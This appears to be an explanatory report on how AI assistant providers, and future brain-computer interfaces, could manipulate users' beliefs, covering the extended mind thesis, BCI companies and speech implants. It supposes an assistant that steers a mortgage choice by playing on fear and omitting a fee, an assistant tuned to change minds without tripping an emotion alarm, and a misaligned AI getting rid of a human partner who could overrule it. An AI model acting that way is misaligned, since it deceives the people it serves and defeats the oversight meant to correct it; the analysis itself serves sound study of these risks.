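# Cloud-connected thinking and the risk that a provider manipulates its users' beliefs

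## How thinking comes to depend on a provider, and what the provider can then do

A cloud service, such as email or online maps, is software that runs on a company's computers and reaches its users over a network. In the last few years people have also begun to use cloud services for part of their thinking, such as asking an assistant to explain a diagnosis or help them weigh up a job offer. The assistant is built around a language model, an AI system that produces text. The company that runs the service, its provider, can see what users put in, change what comes back and switch the service off. Some companies want to connect such services to the brain through a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that records brain activity for use by a computer, stimulates the brain, or does both. The worry is that a provider in this position could change what its users believe in ways they would not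 notice or could not resist.

AI assistants have spread quickly. In October 2025, DataReportal's *Digital 2026* put the users of standalone AI services at well over 1 billion a month. A year later, ChatGPT alone had over 1.2 billion users a week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, which lists "make decisions" among the things they use it for. About 250 million of them speak or dictate to it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). The comparison with Google in that headline is less reliable, because OpenAI has not explained how it calculated the figure, and an outside estimate from mid-2025 data was about 12 percent. None of these figures measures dependence, since someone who asks for one recipe a week counts as much as someone who runs every decision past the assistant.

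Nobody yet offers the brain-connected version to healthy people. Some headsets estimate attention from electrical activity at the scalp, and some Chinese schools have tried one, but researchers doubt how accurate the headsets are. *AI AS IA*, by the philosophers Erler and Müller (2025), describes two-way brain-computer interfaces, which stimulate the brain as well as record from it, as still in research and development. Current implants are built for patients and can read and alter only narrow ranges of brain activity.

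### One request, out and back

Suppose a woman asks her AI assistant whether to fix her mortgage rate for two years or five. Her phone sends the message to the provider's servers, where the provider can record it, along with her account, the time and any file she attached. OpenAI's privacy policy, as quoted in Infinity Compliance's *OpenAI's Privacy Policy and Ads Principles seem at odds*, covers personal information in users' input.

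The provider's software puts her question inside a longer text before passing it to the language model. This text usually opens with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the provider that the user normally never sees. The software may also add notes from her earlier conversations. For finance and health questions, ChatGPT also runs a web search to keep its answers current, which requires selecting the pages the model draws on. A lender whose page isn't selected will probably not appear in the answer.

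Then the model produces a reply. By training the model, the provider has already settled much of the reply's tone and leanings. It can also run another program over the draft to *reword* it, or *refuse* the request and send back an apology. Finally, it can *store* the exchange, perhaps with a short note (mortgage ends in March, worried about rates) that will be added to the text around her next question. She sees only what she typed and what came back, so she can't compare her reply with the one that other instructions would have produced.

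A provider that sells advertising also processes the user's message to choose ads. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Software turns the context of the conversation into search queries and embeddings (numerical representations of that context), then looks for ads that closely match them. A language model trained for the purpose interprets the chat and proposes candidate ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that the system tracks what the user wants across several turns and runs auctions for the placements. The ads appear apart from the answer under a "sponsored" label, according to Search Engine Land, and advertisers cannot see the conversation.

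If the same woman had a hypothetical two-way BCI connected to a cloud service, she could wonder about the mortgage without typing anything. Electrodes would pick up activity in her brain, and software would infer a question from it. Erler and Müller point out that extracting content from brain data will often be probabilistic and rely on other data, including the person's earlier behaviour. The provider's software would therefore determine both what she had asked and what answer she got, and the recording might include thoughts she would never have typed. The middle of the loop would stay the same, but stimulation would replace the screen. She can reread a sentence on a screen or show it to her brother, and she knows that it came from the assistant. She might not know that a change in her own brain activity came from the assistant, and a refusal might seem to her like her own failure to think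 of something.

Even without a BCI, assistants are starting to act before the user asks a question. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, describes personal assistants, called dots, that "find ways to help before you ask". In one example, a dot notices a price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks earlier and starts a refund request once the user approves. This is useful, but it also means that the provider's software has chosen the subject.

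### Observing, shaping and withdrawing

Together, these points in the loop give a provider three powers. It can observe its users by recording and storing their data, shape what they receive by selecting and rewording it, and withdraw the service, either for one request or permanently.

Observing a user helps a provider shape her thinking more precisely. A provider that holds two years of her questions has a fair idea of what frightens her and which kind of argument she gives in to, and her next message shows whether the last wording worked. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises to keep conversations private from advertisers, but its own software still works from them. Shaping also helps the provider observe, because users tell more to an assistant that asks well-judged follow-up questions.

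A provider's power to withdraw a tool matters more when users depend on it. In *"Neural Lace," Extended Cognition, and Privacy* (2017), the legal scholar Jeffrey Vagle imagined a tool so bound up with its user's reasoning that removing it would directly lower the user's abilities. Such a user will put up with a higher price or a changed assistant that would drive a casual user away, and the provider can tell from its records which users are this dependent. Erler and Müller discuss the fear that people who regularly hand their moral and practical reasoning to an AI adviser will lose the ability through lack of practice. If so, the provider can shape their beliefs more easily, because they are worse at spotting a bad answer, and can gain more from the power to withdraw, because they have more to lose. Erler and Müller also fairly reply that nobody blames a man for leaving his retirement savings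 to a trusted financial adviser so that he can spend his time on something else, though this reply depends heavily on the adviser deserving that trust.

Competition should weaken a provider's power over its users because they can switch to another assistant, but they may lose the stored notes that made the old one useful, and the new provider will have the same three powers. Fortune (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of the market for assistant apps fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in about a year, while the share of Google's Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2%. These figures don't show how many users switched, since ChatGPT's share could have fallen because new users chose its rivals.

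### Persuasion and manipulation

Every answer shapes what the reader thinks next, so shaping is not wrong in itself. The usual distinction is between persuasion, which changes a belief by offering reasons or information the person can weigh, and manipulation, which changes a belief or preference by evading or undermining the person's judgement.

In the mortgage example, suppose the assistant recommends the five-year rate, sets out the monthly cost of each option, mentions the fee for leaving early and explains what would happen if rates fell. It has tried to persuade her, and she can check the sums. Now suppose that a lender pays the provider for five-year customers, and that the provider knows from its records that she lies awake worrying about losing the house. The assistant brings up repossessions just before it names the five-year product, and leaves out the fee. Every sentence may be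 true, but the reply relies on her fear and her ignorance of the fee, and she would probably read it differently if she knew about the payment.

People disagree about the cases between these two. Any answer of readable length leaves things out, and a reader can't tell from the text whether something was omitted for brevity or for profit. Frightening the customer isn't proof of manipulation either, because repossession is frightening and an honest adviser might well bring it up. Flattery often works on people who know it is flattery, which counts against the view that manipulation has to be covert. People also disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. If the provider had merely trained its model on whichever replies kept customers, the model might produce the frightening version even though nobody at the company had wanted it. People who think manipulation requires intent would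 not call this manipulation, while those who consider only the effect on the woman's judgement still could.

The transcript alone will often not be enough to settle the matter. One would also need to know what instructions the provider gave, what it trained the model to achieve and who was paying, and the provider holds all of that information.

### Otto and his notebook

How serious it is to interfere with someone's assistant depends partly on what the assistant is to that person. According to the extended mind thesis, a tool outside the head can be part of a person's mind if the person uses it the way people use memory or reasoning. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued for this in two steps in their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*.

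Clark and Chalmers first argue that if we would call a process thinking when it happens inside the head, we should also call it thinking when part of it happens outside. In the computer game Tetris, for example, players have to judge whether a falling shape will fit a gap. Rotating the shape mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while rotating it on the screen takes about 100, plus 200 to select the button. Players rotate shapes on the screen partly to find out whether they fit.

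The second step, which the philosopher Brie Gertler calls the more contentious, is about beliefs. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears of the exhibition, looks up the address and walks there too. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed this before he opened his notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. They add a Twin Otto, identical to Otto from the skin inward, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake and so walks there instead. On their view, the two men have different beliefs because their notebooks differ.

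Not every notebook qualifies. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case:

- He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed it at some time in the past, and it is there because he did.

They call the status of the last one "arguable", since a person might perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering.

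"The Extended Mind" also considers the objection that someone could steal Otto's notebook. It replies that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, and that the mere possibility does not mean she lacks the belief. That seems right for Inga, because such surgery is rare and difficult. The reply is less reassuring for a cloud service, whose provider can alter a stored note for a million customers at once during ordinary maintenance.

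Suppose a company keeps Otto's notebook on its servers and one night changes 53rd to 51st. In the morning Otto reads the entry, accepts it and goes to the wrong street, as Twin Otto does, though Twin Otto's mistake was his own. Clark and Chalmers raise the question of a tampered notebook but give no categorical answer on whether Otto believes the new entry before he reads it. If belief requires past endorsement, the company has planted a false record, which becomes Otto's belief when he reads it. If it doesn't, the company changed his belief while he slept. Either way, the edit works because Otto endorses entries without checking them, a habit that also helps make the notebook part of his mind. With an implant, he wouldn't even need to read the entry, and a later thought experiment involves a memory implant that its maker can edit. Clark and Chalmers also quote a 1992 science-fiction novel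 whose narrator, after being linked to a computer system, asks "how do I know what is system and what is Zhang?"

Today's assistants meet some of the four conditions better than others. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet would probably fail several of them, unless the user were unusually reliant on computers and unusually trusting. An assistant on a phone meets the condition of easy access, and for heavy users it also meets the condition of constancy. Most of its answers don't meet the condition of past endorsement, because the user has never seen them before, so they are more like a colleague's advice than like memory. The notes it keeps about the user are much more like the entries in Otto's notebook.

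Clark and Chalmers suggest near the end of their paper that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person. Stronge (2026), in *The ethics of extension*, quotes a later remark by Chalmers that stealing a smartphone is, on this view, closer to assault than to theft. Stronge complains that Clark and Chalmers leave out the companies that decide what the phone does. On his account, a customer with a phone contract pays monthly rent on part of her own mind and finds adverts in it. This argument depends on the extended mind thesis, which Erler and Müller call controversial. The practical danger exists even if the thesis is false, because the company still sent Otto to 51st Street. If the thesis is true, the company did something to Otto himself rather than just providing a faulty service.

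### Where manipulation could come from

A provider might manipulate its users deliberately. Erler and Müller consider a company that programs its adviser to nudge users towards whatever suits the company or its business partners, even against the users' own ethical commitments. Such a plan requires people to write the instructions and keep them secret, which gives users some protection.

Incentives can produce the same result without a plan. If a team tests two versions of an assistant every month for three years, and each time keeps the one that more people renew, the assistant could drift towards flattery or alarm without anyone having chosen either. Advertising adds another incentive. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ads reached an annualized revenue of $1 billion less than 200 days after their launch. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to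 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to over 100,000 in October, as the company looks for money to cover its AI costs. OpenAI says that ads do not influence answers and that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. The blogger Manton Reece (2026) doubts that the second promise can last, because a company that earns money from ads will find it hard to resist wanting more of them. OpenAI runs ad selection separately from the system that writes replies, which counts in its favour because an advertiser's bid has no obvious way to affect the text. But this separation does not stop the company from later training the model towards whatever brings users back, which subscriptions also reward.

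Outsiders can also act through the provider, with or without its consent. Erler and Müller describe "brain hacking", in which an attacker steals brain data, takes over a device that the BCI controls or, with a two-way BCI, takes over the input to the user's brain. A government may be able to demand data legally instead, and Vagle's example is the dispute between the FBI and Apple over locked iPhones. Apple had been able to unlock older models for investigators with a warrant, but it then built phones to which it held no master key and refused lawful requests for their data. Vagle asks how that dispute would change if the data could be used to reconstruct a person's inner thought processes, and whether anything should then be off limits even with a warrant. An assistant's provider is mostly in Apple's earlier position, because it has to process the conversation to answer and a court can order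 it to hand over whatever it has stored.

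## Plans to connect the human brain to the cloud

The idea of connecting brains to the cloud is older than today's AI assistants. In a 2014 talk, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that within about twenty years tiny robots would enter the brain through its blood vessels and link the neocortex, the outer layer that handles language and planning, to "a synthetic neocortex in the cloud". Someone who needed extra brainpower for a few seconds could then borrow it from a data centre, as a phone does when it runs a search. Martins, Angelica and colleagues quote this prediction at the start of *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* (2019), which sets out their own design for such a connection. Angelica worked at Kurzweil's company.

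Kurzweil still wants to connect the brain to the cloud. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that he became an adviser to Subsense in September 2026 and described smartphones and other external devices as a barrier that slows people's access to AI. Subsense wants its users to inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose. A cap containing magnetic coils would then use the particles to read or stimulate neurons. The company has raised $27 million and is experimenting on mice, but the cap it showed was a non-working mock-up. Subsense hopes to sell to patients first and to consumers later.

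Elon Musk, who founded Neuralink in 2016, has said that the company's purpose is to help with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, by the blogger niplav, quotes his 2017 description of an AI layer of the mind: "It's not some thing that you offload to, it's you." The writer Tim Urban, who reported the remark, wrote that when the AI solved a problem, the user would feel that she had solved it, and when the AI disagreed with her, she would feel as if she were arguing with herself.

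Musk and Urban meant this as an attraction. But unlike Otto, who knew which information came from his notebook, this user would not know which of her thoughts came from the AI.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued along similar lines in a 2017 essay called *The Merge*. He wrote that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so merging with machines is probably the best outcome for humans. He thought the merge had already started, since phones were telling people what to do, social media feeds were determining how they felt and search engines were deciding what they thought. Companies run these services, so by his account people had begun to merge with software that somebody else controlled.

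### Where the companies stand

Sam Altman is a co-founder, in a personal capacity, of Merge Labs, a research lab with no product on sale. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives the startup's mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence "to maximize human ability, agency, and experience", and announces that OpenAI is one of its first investors. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) lists one funding round for the company, of $252 million in January 2026.

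OpenAI says it invested in Merge Labs because people get more out of computers when they can express their intent more directly. It adds that the interfaces will need AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. This makes the promise of agency harder to assess, because a guess about what someone wants can easily become a suggestion. If a Merge Labs device ever connected to ChatGPT, OpenAI would have a financial interest in both the AI's guess about what a user wants and ChatGPT's answer.

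In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) describes how a model might guess what a user wants. She left OpenAI in July 2026 for Conduit, a startup that trains models to turn brain data into text without surgery. She imagines a morning in 2027 when she wears a band around her head while reviewing an AI agent's work. She is confused by the labels on a graph and annoyed by a paragraph. Every ten seconds, Conduit's model turns these vague reactions into written instructions, partly by predicting what she is likely to say, and automatically sends them to the agent. Later, while making coffee, she briefly thinks about a lunch appointment, and the agent starts preparing material for it.

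Bashkansky calls the scene optimistic but highly plausible. The prediction comes from someone who has just joined the company, so it is weak evidence about 2027. It does show that an advocate can see a benefit in software acting on a thought that the user never decided to express. By 2030, in the same account, AI companies train their models to take in Conduit's encoded brain data directly, so she would have no written instruction to check.

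Neuralink is much further along than these startups, though still a long way from Musk's goal. In *The Merge*, the journalist Ashlee Vance describes the first operation, in January 2024, on Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down. Vance writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain", but this overstates what the implant does. It picks up signals from the part of his brain that controls movement and lets him move a cursor. In July 2026, Neuralink released a video of a trial participant steering an electric wheelchair by thought. The Chinese outlet 钛媒体 notes in *420亿估值背后* (2026) that the company is still running clinical trials and needs fuller evidence on safety and effectiveness. Oreskovic estimates that roughly a dozen people have its implants, though other counts are higher.

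Investors have put in more money than these results alone would explain. PL Neuro records $4.32 billion across 31 companies, including $1.24 billion for Neuralink, and the headline of the Chinese analysis values Neuralink at $42 billion. Some of that presumably reflects hopes of selling to healthy people.

### The 2019 design, step by step

Martins and colleagues doubt that electrodes can ever fully connect the brain to the cloud, because electrodes sit in a few fixed places. The brain has about 86 billion neurons and about 240 trillion synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. They propose to monitor every neuron and synapse.

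1. A doctor injects robots a few thousandths of a millimetre across, or smaller, into the bloodstream. (A nasal spray is among the alternatives, as in Subsense's plan.) The robots cross the barrier that separates the blood from the brain and make their way into individual cells.
2. One *endoneurobot* settles in each neuron, at the point where the neuron's electrical pulses usually begin. One *gliabot* enters each of the roughly 85 billion glial cells, which support the neurons, and helps to relay data.
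3. *Synaptobots*, the smallest kind, take up positions beside the synapses. A fleet of about a trillion transport robots delivers them, 24 at a time, in about ten round trips each.
4. The synaptobots record the timing and strength of every pulse that reaches a synapse and pass the data to the endoneurobots. A network of microscopic optical fibres inside the head carries the data to transmitters, which send it to a supercomputer outside.
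5. The supercomputer processes the data and communicates with the cloud. Signals also travel in the other direction, and the robots use them to act on the neurons.

The total flow out of the brain would be about 5.5 × 10¹⁶ bits per second, which Martins and colleagues round up to 6 × 10¹⁶. They base this on an estimate that the brain's synapses together handle 4.3 × 10¹⁵ pulses a second, which works out at about 13 bits per pulse. In 2019 they thought it conceivable that the whole system could be ready between 2039 and 2049.

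Nobody has built any of these robots, or the "nanofactory" that Martins and colleagues expect to make them from a diamond-like material. The robots might also take up too much space in the skull. With one synaptobot per synapse, the synaptobots would fill about 9 percent of the brain's volume, which Martins and colleagues describe as just within a safe limit of 1 to 10 percent. The optical fibres would take up another 30 cubic centimetres, or about 2 percent, which would push the total over the limit. Martins and colleagues allow for synaptobots that monitor ten synapses each, which would solve this problem.

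Their account of the uses is mostly about signals going into the brain. Users could learn facts or skills almost instantly. They could also enter virtual worlds indistinguishable from reality while the robots suppressed the brain's commands to the users' real limbs, eyes and mouth. Virtual assistants in the cloud might respond before a user asked a question if the assistants could predict what the user wanted. Software updates to the whole system would be instantaneous. A manipulative provider could use each of these features to change what someone perceives or believes, and an update could reach every user at once.

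Martins and colleagues say very little about the risk that a provider manipulates its users' beliefs. They list "security/privacy", along with durability and stability, among the things engineers would have to test and certify. They want an ethics board to review every component, and they expect a comprehensive ethical analysis before the technology spreads. They discuss consent in detail only for "transparent shadowing", in which one person experiences part of another's life through the other's senses. The person being shadowed must be willing, and the system would hide that person's private thoughts by default. They ask who should decide which thoughts to screen out, but they don't raise this question about the company running the supercomputer, which would receive everything.

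They do consider the provider's power to cut off a user's service. They note that a United Nations body has condemned the disruption of internet access, and suggest that a brain/cloud interface might one day become a human right. Such a right could protect users from losing the service, but it would not limit what the provider could tell them through it.

### The gap in numbers

Neuralink's published figures make it possible to compare this design with a real device. Its implant has 1,024 electrodes, takes 20,000 samples a second from each, and uses 10 bits per sample:

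1,024 × 20,000 × 10 = 204,800,000 bits per second

The 2019 design calls for about 270 million times as much data. The implant's radio link carries about 1 million bits per second, which is too little even for the implant's own data, so software in the implant has to compress or discard most of what the electrodes pick up.

| Connection | Bits per second | How many times larger the 2019 design is |
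|---|---|---|
| Neuralink's radio link | about 1 × 10⁶ | 55 billion |
| Raw data from 1,024 electrodes | 2 × 10⁸ | 270 million |
| A large transatlantic cable (160 terabits) | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 345 |
| The 2019 design, for one person | 5.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1 |

A factor of 270 million is about 28 doublings. To reach that increase between 2039 and 2049, engineers starting in late 2026 would have to double the data rate every six to ten months.

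The comparison is rough and in some ways unfair to the design, which counts a neuron's pulse at each of the thousands of synapses it reaches. Dividing by the average of 2,800 synapses per neuron reduces the gap from 270 million to about 100,000. Martins and colleagues also cite other estimates of the brain's data rate, from 1.5 × 10¹¹ to 3.2 × 10²⁹ bits per second. On the lowest estimate the gap is only about 700, and on the highest no imaginable engineering could close it. The estimates differ by eighteen orders of magnitude, so nobody really knows how much data a full copy of the brain's activity would contain.

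A provider wouldn't need a full copy to learn a great deal about someone, because forty words of text can reveal a lot and take up only a few thousand bits. So the gap is good evidence that nobody will have a synthetic neocortex soon, but it does little to show that users of a much narrower link would be safe.

One user's brain activity would fill 345 transatlantic cables, so no network could carry everyone's to distant data centres. Martins and colleagues accept that the connection to the cloud would be the bottleneck, and propose selecting data in real time by its relevance to a particular use. Someone's software would have to select the relevant brain activity, as software already does with web pages.

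### Could brain implants make a dictatorship permanent?

The philosopher Susan Schneider has warned that brain chips could give corporations and governments control over people's minds. A company usually needs its customers to keep paying, whereas a government can make an implant compulsory. The two dangers are connected because a company has commercial reasons to collect brain data and to keep the ability to change its devices remotely, and a government can then take over the data and the remote access.

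A 2020 essay, which niplav calls a noteworthy addition to the subject, argues that brain implants could make dictatorships permanent. Dictatorships end when the population revolts, members of the ruling group turn against the leader, or a foreign power invades. Implants that read attitudes would expose rebels before they acted, and implants that alter emotions could stop people from wanting to rebel. Nuclear weapons already deter invasion. A dictatorship with both implants and nuclear weapons would therefore face none of these threats, while democracies could still collapse as they do now. The essay concludes that permanent dictatorships would gradually fill the world.

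The author puts a cautious probability on each step, for the next hundred years:

- Powerful implants become cheap and common: 70 percent.
- At least one government uses them to control a large share of its population: 30 percent.
- This kind of rule spreads to all the major powers: 5 percent.
- It reaches practically everyone: 90 percent.
- It lasts until humanity dies out: 90 percent.

Multiplying these gives 0.85 percent. Less conservative figures give 5.4 percent. The author is only moderately confident that the estimate is right to within a factor of ten.

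The last number is probably the weakest. Even if "until humanity dies out" means just a thousand years, a 90 percent chance of lasting that long requires the risk of collapse to stay at about 1 percent per century, which would be remarkable for any government. The implants would need maintenance and replacement, and a bad update could disable the whole system. Somebody would also have to control the ruling group. Its members could still plot against each other if they stayed free of implants, and if they accepted implants, whoever ran the machines would hold the real power. The author considers a revolt from the top and thinks it unlikely to free anyone, since the winners would inherit the machines. That may be right, but a system that changes hands by coup is less stable than the argument requires.

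The claim that dictatorships would gradually take over also assumes that no dictatorship ever becomes free again. Suppose each free country has a 10 percent chance per century of becoming a dictatorship. If none ever escapes, half of the free countries are gone in under seven centuries, and eventually all of them are. But if each dictatorship has even a 5 percent chance per century of becoming free again, the share of free countries settles at about one-third, which is grim but very different from permanent global tyranny. Free countries might also use the technology to protect themselves, for example by having generals prove under a brain scan that they are not planning a coup.

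Complex thoughts probably take a different form in each brain, so a system that detected disloyalty in one person might need long retraining for the next. People might also learn to think forbidden thoughts in ways the machine missed. The author assumed that such implants would be easier to build than AI with human-level general ability, but this now looks unlikely because AI has advanced much faster than implants since 2020. A government with very capable AI could watch and persuade its citizens through their phones long before it could do so through implants.

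Most of these objections are to the words "global" and "permanent". They apply much less to the claim that one government might take over implants that people had accepted for other reasons. That would require only a moderately capable device, many users and a provider that could not refuse an order. Even a temporary takeover could ruin the lives of a generation.

### Would merging protect people from AI?

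Musk and Altman both present merging as a defence. Martins and colleagues also suggest that joining human brains to computers could prevent the dangers of "unbridled" artificial general intelligence. If that were true, it might justify taking some risk with providers.

Even on the 2019 schedule, the interface would arrive between 2039 and 2049, too late to protect anyone from an AI built before then. Supporters of a more modest link could reply that they need only a better connection than a keyboard, not the full design.

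Niplav, who claims no expertise in neuroscience, found no clear explanation of how merging with AI would make it safe. Most proposals amounted to faster interaction between people and computers. This could help a supervisor follow an AI's reasoning as it happened and notice a bad plan sooner. But if an implant makes the supervisor twice as fast and the AI then becomes twice as capable, that advantage disappears. Once the AI is better at most of the task, the human partner slows it down, and companies that leave the human out will do better. A badly aligned AI would also have a reason to get rid of a partner who could overrule it.

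The sharper disagreement is about manipulation. Sceptics ask why an AI that can already manipulate people through text should get a direct connection to their brains. Niplav adds that people have long practice in resisting each other's words, but nothing has prepared the brain to resist an attack on its neurons. A link that only reads brain activity would avoid that danger, but it would still show the AI how the user reacted to each sentence, perhaps before she knew it herself, and so help it choose the next one.

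Other people think an implant could help protect its user from manipulation. An experienced meditator can sometimes notice anger or fear rising before acting on it. An implant might do the same for everybody, by detecting that a conversation was stirring up a strong emotion and alerting the user in time for her to step back. It could keep working even when she was too upset to watch herself. If she knew someone was trying to manipulate her, she would be harder to sway than a person with no implant.

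This is a reasonable hope, and current evidence can't rule it out. But such an alarm would detect fear, which is a poor guide to manipulation. In the mortgage example, it would go off if an honest adviser mentioned repossession, but not if the assistant calmly left out the fee. If the assistant's provider also ran the alarm, it could train the assistant on the alarm's readings until the assistant found wording that changed her mind without setting off the alarm.

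So the case for protection is strongest for a device that only reads brain signals, keeps its data away from the assistant's provider and answers to the user alone. The plans described here mostly don't meet these conditions. Kurzweil and Martins want signals to flow in both directions, and Bashkansky expects AI companies to receive the brain data directly. Niplav came to view brain-computer interfaces slightly more favourably, but still thought other work on AI safety was a better use of effort.

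## What brain implants can read and change today

Implants can read what a paralysed person is trying to say, and the best do it well enough for everyday conversation. They depend on a language model to pick the most likely words, so whoever runs that model has some influence over the wording. Devices that stimulate the brain are much cruder. They can cause a sensation, shift a mood or, in one unusual case, change a person's taste in music, but no existing device can put a chosen belief into someone's head. Researchers disagree about how much further brain stimulation could go.

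### How a speech implant finds the words

The best-documented speech implant belongs to a man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. Researchers call him T15. In 2023 surgeons placed 256 electrodes in his speech motor cortex, the area that sends commands to the lips, tongue and voice box. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe what happens when he tries to talk:

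1. The electrodes pick up the electrical pulses of nearby neurons, and software measures this activity in slices of a fiftieth of a second.
2. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates how likely it is that he is attempting each of 39 English speech sounds, or none.
3. A simple language model, based on which words tend to follow which, turns the sounds into words from a vocabulary of 125,000. They appear on a screen as he goes.
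4. When he stops, the software draws up a list of candidate sentences. A larger language model scores them for plausibility, and the final version typically appears in just under two seconds.
5. He can correct the sentence by looking at buttons on the screen, rate its accuracy and have a synthetic copy of his old voice read it out.

The language models matter because the estimates of the sounds are unreliable. In *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity*, Khanday (2026) decoded a patient's recordings without an external language model. About 24 percent of the characters were wrong, often because the software misplaced the breaks between words. Another system, described in *Decoding the decoder* (2026), generated several candidates and rescored them, which cut the share of wrong words from 25.6 to 19.4 percent. Scoring for plausibility alone didn't work well enough, because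 the most likely English sentence is often not the one the person was attempting.

The final choice is therefore a compromise between the brain signals and the language model. Cinà (2026), in *Jev Matches 7B Language Models for Speech-Neuroprosthesis Rescoring*, writes it as a weighted sum, after putting both scores on the same scale:

total score = (1 − α) × decoder's score + α × language model's score

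The decoder's score is based on the brain signals and the simple word model. α sets the larger language model's share of the total weight, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), and the decoder's score gets the rest. Cinà tested three models on T15's recordings and tuned α for each. The best values were 0.30 and 0.45 for two openly available models, and 0.90 for Jev, a commercial model that runs on its provider's computers. An α of 0.90 gives Jev nine times the decoder's weight. With Jev, the share of wrong words fell from 8.1 to 7.5 percent. Further tuning reduced it to 6.9 percent and lowered α to 0.75, which still gave Jev three times the decoder's weight. However, the final sentence had to be one of the hundred or so that the decoder had proposed.

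In tests where T15 repeated sentences from a screen, his system got up to 99.2 percent of the words right. The table compares his results with those of an earlier implant listed in *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a typing implant described in Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, and a Mandarin system described in Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026). Each row describes one person.

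| System and task | Speed per minute | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| T15, prompted, trying to speak aloud | 31 words | over 99% of words |
| T15, prompted, mouthing silently | 50 words | 96.5% of words |
| T15, everyday conversation | 56 words | 92% of sentences at least mostly right, by his own rating |
| 2023 implant on the brain's surface, 1,024-word vocabulary | 78 words | 74.5% of words |
| Typing by attempted finger movements (faster of two users) | 22 words | 98.4% of words |
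| Mandarin, trying to speak aloud | 80 characters | over 95% |
| Mandarin, silent | 110 characters | over 90% |

The Shanghai team has not published a paper on the Mandarin system, which uses a second implant to read the signals behind the language's tones. Jones (2026), in *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, also warns against ranking such systems by their scores, because they use different vocabularies and tasks, and because a score that covers only the words a system supports can overstate what its user can say. T15's figures come from everyday use, which avoids part of this problem. Over nearly two years he produced about 183,000 sentences, kept a full-time job and spoke roughly eight times as fast as he could through an interpreter.

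One sentence that he rated "mostly correct" came out as "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". Because a language model smooths the output, a wrong sentence can be as fluent as a right one, so a listener can't hear the error.

### Can an implant read private thoughts?

T15 has to try to speak before his system produces anything. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same kind of implant could pick up words that people only say in their heads. In four participants, including T15, imagined words produced a weaker version of the same pattern of brain activity as attempted ones.

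Three of the participants then imagined whole sentences while the software decoded them. With a 50-word vocabulary, it got between 14 and 33 percent of the words wrong. Two people tried the full 125,000-word vocabulary, and the error rate rose to between 26 and 54 percent.

Those participants were imagining sentences on request, which is quite different from having their private thoughts overheard. So the researchers also set tasks that might prompt inner speech without mentioning it. One woman memorised a row of three arrows and then moved a joystick to match. The software could partly recover the directions from her speech area, presumably because she was repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself, but it couldn't when she memorised the same movements as a drawing. A second participant showed a similar but weaker effect. When two people counted coloured shapes, the numbers the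 software decoded tended to rise as they counted.

Free thought was much harder to decode, and Kunz and colleagues could not recover complete, intelligible sentences from it. When participants thought about a favourite film quotation, for example, the output was mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. The researchers suggest that decoding may work only for thoughts that people put into words, such as a number they are holding in mind. People hold most of their beliefs without putting them into words. Someone who trusts her bank doesn't keep telling herself so, and a speech implant would have nothing to pick up until she thought about the subject in words.

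A decoder trained only on attempted speech picked up some inner speech by accident. Kunz and colleagues tried two safeguards. They trained one decoder to treat inner speech as silence, which worked on recordings but still needs a live test. They also built a system that stayed locked until the user thought of a keyword. It responded correctly 98.75 percent of the time with one participant. Both safeguards are software, so they protect users much better against accidental decoding than against a provider that can update the implant.

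Recordings from other parts of the brain may reveal more. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?* describes recordings from the posterior parietal cortex, which is involved in planning and attention. While a volunteer played blackjack, some neurons there tracked the running total of the hand, and others became active when the player decided whether to take another card. The same research group decoded inner speech from a tiny vocabulary in two people. Tom Oxley, who runs the implant company Synchron, expects that combining brain data with other digital data will reveal more and more about people's inner lives. Maryam Shanechi, an engineer who builds models of brain activity, is sceptical because the data needed to train such systems is hard to get.

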